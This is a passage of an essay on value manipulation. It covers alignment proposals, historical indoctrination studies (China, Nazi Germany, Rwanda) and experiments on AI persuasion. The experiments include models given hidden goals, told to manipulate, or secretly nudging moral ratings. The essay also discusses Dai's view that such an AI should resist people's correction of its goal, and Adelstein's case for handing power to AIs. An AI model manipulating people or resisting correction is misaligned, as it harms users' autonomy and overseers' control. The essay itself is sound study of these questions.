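3. Simulating the group would take far too much computing power. So the designers add a hint, which is that the AI can serve its goal by learning from actual people.
4. The AI learns from actual people, for instance by imitating them or inferring their values, but only as a means to the final goal.
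5. If actual people become corrupt, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what to do directly from its final goal.

One commenter suggested building this so that the AI treats what actual people say as evidence of what the idealised group would say. Suppose the AI has no idea whether the group would approve of a plan, and actual people agree with the group nine times out of ten. If they approve, the AI can be 90% confident that the group would too. But if manipulation has reduced their agreement to five times out of ten, their approval is no evidence, and the AI has to rely on other evidence.

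The AI might not be able to tell that this has happened. Shah first understood the proposal to mean that the AI would ignore people once they started contradicting one another a lot. Dai said the AI should instead start inferring the group's views as soon as it could, because everybody's values might go wrong in the same direction.

Shah objected that people who are in a situation often judge it better than people who think about it from somewhere safe, and gave Hitchens's waterboarding as an example. For people who had known only a sheltered virtual world, real life would itself be a distributional shift.

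Christiano and Dai replied that the idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement, even waterboarding, once they had worked out how to do it safely. Unlike actual people, they wouldn't have to face strange new situations before they were ready. Shah then withdrew his claim that he would trust actual people more.

Christiano also mentioned that the idealised people might conclude that they were probably in a simulation and behave differently, or might favour themselves over the people they were supposed to represent. Another commenter pointed out that an idealised human may be an inaccurate prediction of a real one. The predicted human would then make worse decisions than a real human in the same surroundings, and would be useful only because those surroundings were so much better.

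A more serious difficulty is that this AI would have to resist correction. Dai said that it should protect itself from actual people, since they might become corrupt at any time without its noticing, and should resist any attempt by them to change its final goal. But people might want to change the goal because they had discovered that the designers described the idealised group badly, and the AI might be unable to tell this from corruption. Christiano suggested that an AI could accept correction from idealised humans instead of actual ones, but that wouldn't help if the mistake was in the description of the idealised humans.

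Dai accepted that even idealised humans would not be perfectly safe. He thought it might be safer still to teach an AI to do philosophy, so that it could work out for itself what is good. Shah was pessimistic about any AI that had to improve on thousands of years of moral thought at the first attempt, without human feedback. Dai was pessimistic too, but mainly because he expected somebody to build dangerous AI before anyone had turned these ideas into something safe.

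### Handing the weightiest decisions to AI

In 2018 Dai also mentioned the option of transferring power from people, who are probably unsafe, to AIs designed from the start to be safe. Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues for this at length in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). He argues that evolution was indifferent to morality and left people with only limited virtue, whereas designers could make AIs as compassionate and honourable as they liked. He adds that AIs could become much cleverer than people and make decisions much faster. He wants AIs to think hard about morality and change their minds for good reasons, rather than preserve today's human values.

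He doesn't think it would be enough for AIs to advise people. He expects most people would ignore an AI that concluded that the suffering of wild animals was enormously important. People would accept the moral corrections they minded least, so the remaining errors would be the ones they most wanted to keep. He compares a human veto over wise AIs to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But everyone can see that Carlsen is better than the beginner because chess has clear winners, and nobody can check in the same way that an AI is better at ethics.

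Adelstein guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world. If people stay in charge, he expects that no moral view will guide the world, and he guesses that such a world would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On these figures, keeping people in charge would mean losing more than 99% of the future's potential value. The guesses depend heavily on the prospect of filling distant space with huge numbers of happy digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). Someone who cares less about creating extra happy beings may see much less to gain.

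He doesn't want to hand over power until people have strong evidence that the AIs are aligned and good at philosophy, that their preferences are stable, and that they remain willing to revise their values. He also wants the AIs to have done well at less important tasks first, such as running a company. If people hand over power early, he thinks they should keep a legal way to take it back, much like a constitutional convention. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

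Although this might seem to disenfranchise humanity, Adelstein argues that nearly all future minds may be digital, so refusing them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings. He expects that simply giving them those rights would eventually lead to AIs making almost all important decisions.

A reader on the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, objected that companies and states can rewrite their AIs' minds, and that whoever had that access could capture every institution at once. Adelstein replied that AIs controlled by such owners presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that he favours a handover only to virtuous AIs. The reader answered that owners could build virtuous AIs to encourage the handover and change them afterwards.

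The reader makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Adelstein's essay suggests safeguards, such as an international project to build the AIs, or a rule that the leading companies' AIs must all agree on a plan. But the people running these safeguards could also be tempted by power, so handing decisions to AI doesn't remove the need for trustworthy people.

It would also require people to judge which AIs are good at moral philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a sequel to the essay, Adelstein accepts that philosophical answers generally can't be verified, but he thinks people are reasonably likely to build AIs that can solve philosophical questions. One idea is to have AIs design the tests for other AIs. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that this sort of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. They also discussed how people could recognise philosophy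 they weren't able to evaluate. If people reject whatever sounds weird to them, they may end up with AIs with mediocre moral views.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs' philosophical ability in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably be able to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

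One optimistic commenter argued that people would easily notice if their AIs were bad at philosophy, and wouldn't willingly give power to AIs they knew were incompetent. This seems too hopeful, given how much participants in the flattery experiments trusted the flattering chatbot. Another commenter made the stronger argument that if AIs become as good as the best human philosophers on today's questions, there is no special reason to expect them to do worse than people on unfamiliar ones. That would be a good reason to prefer AIs to people when somebody has to decide quickly. But it doesn't show that either would decide well, and it is no reason to hurry if the decision can wait.

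### Stopping to buy time

Dai now thinks that without a long pause in AI development, for which he suggests several decades, people will probably fail to deal adequately with at least one of the dangers that would remain even if AI never seized power. People may need to understand consciousness before they can treat AIs well. The economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power in a way that has no good solution. Researchers may have to understand what makes philosophical reasoning good before they can defend people against AI persuasion. Dai expects that reaching this understanding could take decades at least, judging by comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics.

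He also worries that if researchers start a movement to solve these problems without saying early on that there may not be enough time, people will build careers and reputations on their favourite solutions. He fears they will then be harder to convince that a pause is needed. Dai knows of only one professional philosopher, Amanda Askell, who works at any AI company, and he compares these companies to a firm trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. He sees the shortage of competent philosophers as a sign that civilisation isn't ready for advanced AI.

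One of Dai's critics argued that philosophy doesn't have to be so slow, because theoretical computer science has finally made many of these problems tractable. The critic wanted researchers to keep working on friendly AI while others tried to ban the unfriendly kind. Another commenter went further than Dai and wanted a ban, perhaps permanent, on any AI more capable than humanity, while people gradually became more capable themselves.

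The most common reply to proposals like Dai's is that nobody could achieve such a pause. One commenter, who had held this view since the early 1990s, expected at most a "speed bump" too short to help, even if people agreed that a pause was desirable. Another doubted that decades would be enough, since people have tried for centuries to ensure that those who act on others' behalf do so faithfully, and still haven't found a general solution.

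A pause may be both necessary and infeasible. If so, people will have to rely on remedies that may not be ready, and should expect a higher risk than if a pause were possible. Feasibility also depends partly on what people say, because governments have less reason to consider a pause if researchers never mention that one may be needed.

During a pause, people would also still face the dangers that don't depend on AI. If those carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over a 30-year pause would be about 26%. This would count against a pause only if advanced AI would have reduced the risk. But Dai expects that by default advanced AI would bring new dangers faster than people could learn to handle them.

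Even a pause of a year or two would allow time for some of the work on Christiano's list, such as changing the default settings of chatbots and testing whether long-term use changes people's values. It would do little for problems that philosophers need decades to solve.

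## How far people's values have been changed on purpose without AI

Dai fears value manipulation, and so assumes that a determined manipulator can succeed. Governments, churches and advertisers have tried to change people's values for centuries without AI, and their record gives some idea of how hard it is. The record is difficult to interpret, because a government that rewrites textbooks or takes over radio stations usually changes much else at the same time. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an accident of geography or administration exposes some people to a message but not other, similar people.

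It also matters whether a message changed people's values, their beliefs or only their behaviour. A man who joins a massacre because the militia will kill him if he refuses has changed only his behaviour.

### A new politics textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced a new high-school curriculum, including a politics course openly designed to shape students' ideology. Provinces switched in different years, so students who started high school a year apart could have entirely different textbooks. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). They compared year groups before and after the switch in each province, and used provinces that didn't switch in those years to account for other changes over time.

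Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of unlimited democracy. Most of these shifts were between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to somewhere between about the 54th and 58th percentiles.

Another measure is the persuasion rate, the share of people not already holding a view who adopt it because of the message. Three years of compulsory lessons with an exam at the end had a median persuasion rate of 8% across all the questions, compared with 3% to 8% in an earlier study of Fox News. But the rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of the questions.

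The government failed altogether to achieve some of its aims. Students didn't become keener on protecting the environment, and their sense of national identity hardly changed. They invested less in stocks and bonds, but didn't become more active in politics or cooperate more with ethnic minorities.

Much of what did change was belief. The new books were more informative about some things (the word "election" appeared 120 times, up from twice), and their readers knew more about China's local elections. The doubts about markets and unlimited democracy are closer to values, but those results were less robust. The effect on views of markets was not statistically significant among students who had specialised in science. When the researchers surveyed 347 students who had not answered the first time, the results on whether to trust the wisdom of the masses were quite different.

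The changes that did occur lasted at least a few years, and were about as large among older students as among those who had just left school. They occurred even though all the students could find other views online and knew that the Party had political reasons for what it taught. Some students may have given safe answers, but if the new books had simply made them more agreeable, one would expect their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general to have risen too, and it did not.

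### Children who grew up under the Nazis

A much longer-lasting effect appears in Germany. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 covering 264 towns and cities. It counted people as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10% of those born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. The gap was 5.8 percentage points after adjusting for education and other characteristics. Those born in the 1930s were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, more than fifty years before the surveys.

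They also scored higher on a broader measure that included questions about whether Jews should have equal rights and how they would feel about having a Jewish neighbour or relative. The answers reflect values as well as mistaken beliefs, so this is the best evidence that a government can deliberately change people's values for life.

The effect depended heavily on what local people already thought. Voigtländer and Voth compared towns by the share of the vote that openly antisemitic parties had won between 1890 and 1912. Their estimates imply that being born in the 1930s added about 4 percentage points to the share of committed antisemites where those parties had won no votes, and about 8 points where they had averaged 10% of the vote.

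The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not help to explain the increase. Voigtländer and Voth conclude by elimination that schools and the Hitler Youth probably caused most of it. Every town had both, so there was no town without them to use as a comparison. The same children also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger, which may have affected their views of outsiders. Those experiences would not easily explain why the effect was so much larger in places with a history of antisemitic voting, but children there could have learned some of the prejudice from their parents and neighbours.

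About nine in ten of this generation were not committed antisemites by the time of the surveys. Nobody knows how many of them had been committed antisemites in 1945 and later changed their minds.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of at least 500,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them and sometimes broadcast where to find particular victims. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to measure the station's effect by comparing radio coverage in 1,065 villages with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. He relied on the fact that hills block the signal to some villages, and which villages they block is close to random after accounting for distance from the transmitter, altitude and district.

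Villages with better RTLM reception had more participants in the genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the broadcasts led about 51,000 of the people prosecuted to take part, or 10% of the total. The share was 29% among militia members and organisers. About three quarters of the effect on this group occurred in villages near those with reception, apparently because listeners recruited others or led attacks there. Coverage by another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect. RTLM's effect was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher.

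These figures measure only behaviour. RTLM encouraged hatred, but it also told listeners that the government wanted Tutsis dead, that killers could keep their victims' property, and that anyone who refused would count as an accomplice of the enemy. The militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A person could have acted for these reasons without hating Tutsis any more than before.

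Other researchers doubt the radio mattered so much. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the signal, not who listened. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in neighbours' homes, and Danning suggests they may also have carried radios to the fields, as people did in Zambia and Kenya. One militia member spent his mornings on his shop roof with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Danning also found that leaving radio coverage out of the statistical model hardly worsened its predictions of where violence would be high.

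Neither objection seems decisive. If people in villages with poor coverage also heard the broadcasts, comparing them with villages that had good coverage would usually make the station's effect look smaller than it was. And an influence that caused a tenth of the violence could easily do little to improve predictions of it. In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, written for FIRE, the free-speech group that employed him, Danning himself accepts that his results don't prove the broadcasts had no effect.

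In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) used what they describe as more accurate measures of RTLM coverage and participation in the violence. Violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, but they found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. They suggest that the broadcasts helped create the critical mass of people needed to start the killing.

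This fits what the killers told the political scientist Scott Straus. He interviewed 210 of them, and most had been mobilised by people in their own area. He thinks radio coordinated elites and spurred on some hardliners but was not the main reason most ordinary people joined in. According to Danning's account of Straus's work, the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. The 10% estimate is therefore doubtful, though RTLM probably helped the violence start sooner. Whether or not the estimate is right, the case is poor evidence that a few months of radio can give a population new values.

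### Why most persuasion fails

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most people assume. He reasons that if listeners easily believed claims that harmed them, they would have done better to stop listening, and human communication would have collapsed. So people must have evolved ways of checking what they hear. They compare it with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests, and look for good reasons to change their minds. When these checks give no clear answer, people usually keep the view they had.

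According to *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of Mercier's book, virtually all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail. UnHerd, in an article based partly on an interview with Mercier, reports his view that even Hitler's speeches did not win over most Germans. He also thinks that many people who profess absurd beliefs, such as flat-earthers, keep them separate from the rest of their lives. On this account, propaganda often succeeds by giving people a justification for what they already wanted to do.

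Elections are a good test because campaigns spend heavily on persuasion and researchers can randomly choose which voters to contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments in the United States and added nine new ones, which increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact months before an election often appeared to work when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had disappeared by election day.

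They found exceptions. One organisation ran experiments early in the campaign to learn which kinds of voters were persuadable, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman explain in a short guide for campaigns that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polling, experience and intuition. An average effect of zero can therefore include some people whom the right approach would persuade, and the organisation found them by testing rather than by understanding them better.

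Mercier's evolutionary argument has a gap, because checks that evolved to protect the listener protect other people much less. People may be quite good at rejecting messages that would lose them money and still accept ones that would lead to strangers' deaths. A German child who believed lies about Jews, for example, seldom suffered for the mistake, and disagreeing with a teacher could be dangerous.

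### What distinguishes the successes from the failures

Competition explains part of the difference. American voters in a general election have already heard from both parties many times, so Kalla and Broockman were measuring what one more contact adds. Their result is weak evidence of what one party could do if it ran every school and silenced the other side. Yanagizawa-Drott gives a similar explanation for the weaker effect of RTLM among better-educated Rwandans, who could read newspapers that opposed the government. But small effects don't require a monopoly, since the Chinese students had the internet.

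Age probably matters too. The successful programmes in China and Germany reached people who were still at school, while the failed campaigns addressed adults, most of whom already supported a party. Germans who were already adults in 1933 lived under the same propaganda as the schoolchildren but were less antisemitic than them decades later. However, the schoolchildren also got far more propaganda, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. The comparison with the failed campaigns has the same problem, because a curriculum lasts for years and a doorstep conversation only a few minutes.

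There is better evidence that agreement with existing prejudice matters. Voigtländer and Voth's results show this for schools, and Danning describes a study by Adena and colleagues (2015) that found something similar for radio. Nazi broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had long been common, and to fewer where it had been rare. Cantoni and colleagues mention that policies to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century also backfired.

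Coercion can produce obedience without any of these conditions, and much faster. None of the studies tests whether it also changes people's values later, but it may, since someone who has taken part in an atrocity has a motive to believe the victims deserved it.

The two bodies of evidence are therefore fairly compatible. Most people resist most messages, as Mercier says, but a persuasion rate of 8% would still matter politically. If 500,000 out of a million students did not already hold a view, that rate would mean 40,000 of them adopted it. A small minority of fanatics may be enough for mass violence if everybody else goes along.

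### Feeds that decide what people see

Spreading a message through schools is slow and expensive because it takes thousands of trained teachers and years of each pupil's time. Broadcasting made this much cheaper. RTLM covered parts of Rwanda with two transmitters, one of 1,000 watts and one of 100. But everyone heard the same programme, and anyone could tell who was behind it. A social media company can instead show each user a different selection of posts, without writing any of them.

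During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta tested whether the way Facebook and Instagram select posts affected users' politics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Some kept the usual ranked feed, and the others saw the newest posts first. Over three months, those with the newest-first feed spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different content, including more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party, didn't detectably change.

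In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut by about a third how much users saw from people and pages that shared their politics, and again found no measurable effect on attitudes.

These large, careful experiments are evidence against the idea that ranking by itself quickly makes people extreme. They are weaker evidence about the effects of growing up with such feeds, or of changing them for a whole society at once, since the participants' friends mostly kept the usual feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) also reports that Meta had introduced emergency changes around the election to reduce misinformation. So the normal feed in the comparison may have been less harmful than usual.

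A smaller experiment did change how people felt. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign who agreed to install a browser extension. The extension used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures. It moved these posts down the feed for some people and moved more of them up for others. After ten days, those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this change to about three years of the recent growth in hostility between American parties.

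A two-point change is small for any one person, and the experiment doesn't establish that it would last. Feeling colder towards a party is also not the same as having new values. But the method is new, in that a university team changed the mix of posts for each person separately, without the company's help, and shifted feelings in both directions. Such changes are very hard to notice, because every post is genuine and users can't see what is missing. Mercier's checks apply to messages, so a reader can ask whether a post is plausible and whether its writer is honest without knowing that someone has changed the mix.

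### Drugs that change moral choices

A drug can alter a decision without any message. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 175 healthy adults a single dose of citalopram, levodopa or a placebo. Citalopram is a common antidepressant that acts on serotonin, and levodopa is a treatment for Parkinson's disease that raises dopamine. Participants then chose between more money with a larger number of painful electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. In some choices the shocks were for the participant, and in others they were for an anonymous stranger. The researchers used these choices to work out how much money participants would give up to prevent each shock.

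| Treatment | To spare themselves one shock | To spare a stranger one shock |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |
| Levodopa | 35p | 35p |

People on the placebo cared more about a stranger's pain than their own, at least when they would profit from the pain. Citalopram made people more reluctant to cause pain to anyone. Levodopa removed the extra concern for the stranger.

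This changed how people weighed money against harm, which is closer to their values than trust in officials is. But the change followed a single dose in a laboratory, so it doesn't show what years of treatment would do. Millions of people take antidepressants, and nobody has reported that they have become a group with its own distinct morals.

A pill is a cheap and fast way to manipulate people, and someone who doesn't know they have taken it would have little reason to suspect it. But it is much less precise than a textbook, because no known drug can make people support a particular party or hate a particular minority. A government could try to use a drug to make a population more docile or less concerned about others, but it would have to dose people regularly, and doctors or chemists could detect the drug. Such a government could use the case for compulsory moral enhancement as a respectable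 excuse.

### What this implies for a future without advanced AI

A government without advanced AI could still shift its people's values, but it would probably need to control the schools for a long time. As an invented example, suppose children inherit their parents' view on some question, and schools win over 8% of those in each generation who would otherwise disagree with the government. Support that starts at 50% would reach about 78% after ten generations, or about 250 years. If 5% of supporters in each generation also abandoned the government's view, support would never get above about 62%. A regime could change values faster by terrorising dissenting parents or by teaching children what their neighbours already believed.

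Few regimes last that long. Other countries ended Nazi rule after twelve years, and committed antisemitism was much rarer among Germans born after 1950. But Voigtländer and Voth found that towns where the indoctrination had been most effective still had more antisemitism among people born after 1975, beyond what their earlier voting would predict. Ending the indoctrination allowed German society to recover, but only partly. A government that no rival could defeat would be more dangerous, because it could keep teaching the same thing until nobody was left to object, which would be a form of lock-in.

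The more immediate danger is that people can be organised to kill without first changing their values. Rwanda's extremists had a population with existing grievances, a war, armed militias and a way to announce that killing would go unpunished. Cheap media will probably make that kind of coordination easier whether or not AI improves, and teaching people to recognise false arguments would only partly prevent it. Courts that punish killers and police who don't join the killing may matter more.

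Without AI, labour costs would continue to limit attempts to persuade people individually. A feed can choose among posts that people have already written, but it can't answer a reader's particular doubts. Canvassers can answer them, but only one household at a time and usually with no lasting effect. Chatbots have already begun to remove this limit. Without them, anyone who wanted to argue separately with ten million people would need a huge number of skilled persuaders, and would have to keep those persuaders convinced too.

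## Whether AI makes it easier to change people's values on purpose

Researchers have tested whether AI systems can change what people choose, what they believe, which policies they support and what they judge to be wrong. There are large, careful experiments on choices, beliefs and political attitudes, but very few on values.

Most of these experiments also study persuasion of every kind, including persuasion with true and relevant facts, which is not value manipulation.

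### Choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained AI systems to steer people in simple computer games. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options. The AI controlled when each option gave a reward, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. Players still chose the option the AI was steering them towards about 70% of the time. In another game, the AI arranged a series of symbols so that players made more mistakes when responding to them.

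These are adversarial examples in the strict sense, and the AI used no arguments. But it controlled everything the players could learn about the game, which no manipulator can do in ordinary life, and the players' goal of winning never changed.

A team at Google DeepMind studied more realistic choices in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, two fictitious investment funds or two fictitious food supplements. Some then read cards that favoured one side. Others discussed the question with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one version its instructions forbade deception, and in the other they told it to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion,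 for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their pay.

The percentages below come from the study's published counts. The rows on changing sides include only people who initially disagreed with the promoted side.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
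| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up pay to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed opinions more than behaviour, and it did best on investments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may simply have taught people more about the funds than the cards did. On supplements, participants found the AI repetitive and less helpful, and the cards were unusually persuasive.

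Telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies on policy questions that contained a manipulative tactic from 9% to 30%, but hardly changed its success. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change of opinion. The manipulative version was clearly better at getting people to change sides only on supplements. Results in India differed from those in Britain and America on most measures, so findings from those two countries may not apply elsewhere.

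### Beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked roughly 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. A chatbot then argued against it in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and was still that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims and rated almost all of them true.

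This benefited the participants, and it is evidence that people respond to good reasons even on subjects where they are known for ignoring them. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that AI can also effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Either way, the conversations changed what people thought was true, which need not change what they value. For example, someone who stops believing that doctors are hiding a cure for cancer still wants sick people to get well.

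### Political attitudes

Support for a policy depends on both beliefs and values. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 responses from British adults who had discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted their ratings 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the shift remained a month later.

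The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but the British experiments were much larger and are probably more reliable on that point.

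The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When GPT-4o concentrated on giving information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods they tested would move people by 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average version. The errors seem to be a by-product, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. If so, a manipulator gains little by lying but also has little reason to check the AI's claims.

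People's views of well-known politicians are harder to change. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement achieves, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. In Massachusetts, a similar conversation about legalising psychedelic drugs moved opinion by at least ten points, perhaps because voters had thought less about the subject. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, though all had instructions to stick to the facts.

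Nature Asia points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could have made them more resistant than people who don't know. But unlike most voters, they had agreed to listen.

### Competition with human experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against expert human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were chatting with a human or a machine.

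| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI's average. Of the participants who at first opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

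The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. This is some evidence against the idea that AI has found weaknesses in people's minds that human persuaders don't know about.

More worryingly, participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Mercier argues that people protect themselves by checking what they hear for plausibility and honesty. Those checks did little here, perhaps because the claims arrived too fast and participants had no earlier experience of the speaker.

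The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Actions without a change of mind

People's opinions can change without their actions changing, and vice versa. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

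The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. In the experiments with human experts, AI also increased donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by about 21p, compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased them by about 7p. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

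These results matter because someone can sometimes organise people without changing what they care about, as in Rwanda. But signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing, so we can't infer much from the experiments about whether AI could talk sympathisers into doing something dangerous or cruel.

### An experiment on moral judgements

The experiment that comes closest to testing deliberate value manipulation is much smaller. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes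 and then rated the same act again.

The chatbot discussed four of the acts and tried to change the participant's rating of each without admitting it. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot pushed towards leniency, and if it was below 5, towards strictness. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot could push either way. The other four acts were controls, for which a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

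| Acts | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Pushed towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Controls | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 of the 47 participants received both kinds of push, because the others never rated a discussed act low enough. Among those 26, ratings of the acts they were pushed to judge more leniently fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and then to 6.97. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

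Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is only indirect evidence, because people can know that someone is arguing for something and still find them likeable and convincing.

#### Regression to the mean

A person's rating of the same act varies a little from one occasion to the next. A very high rating is often partly due to the person judging the act more harshly than usual, so their next rating will tend to be lower. Very low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This is called regression to the mean. Because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, regression would look exactly like successful persuasion.

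Suppose someone's ratings average 5.5, and the second time they rate the same acts, each rating moves a fifth of the way towards that average. An act first rated 7.5 would fall to 7.1, and one first rated 3.5 would rise to 3.9, without any chatbot. The two would still average 5.5, so the control row in the table could look stable even if the high and low ratings within it were both moving.

Teng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by splitting the control acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. In the few minutes between the first two ratings, scores did not change detectably for either group, but they did for the acts the chatbot had discussed. The difference was barely significant for leniency (p = 0.045) and clearer for strictness (p = 0.008). So regression to the mean probably does not explain the immediate shift.

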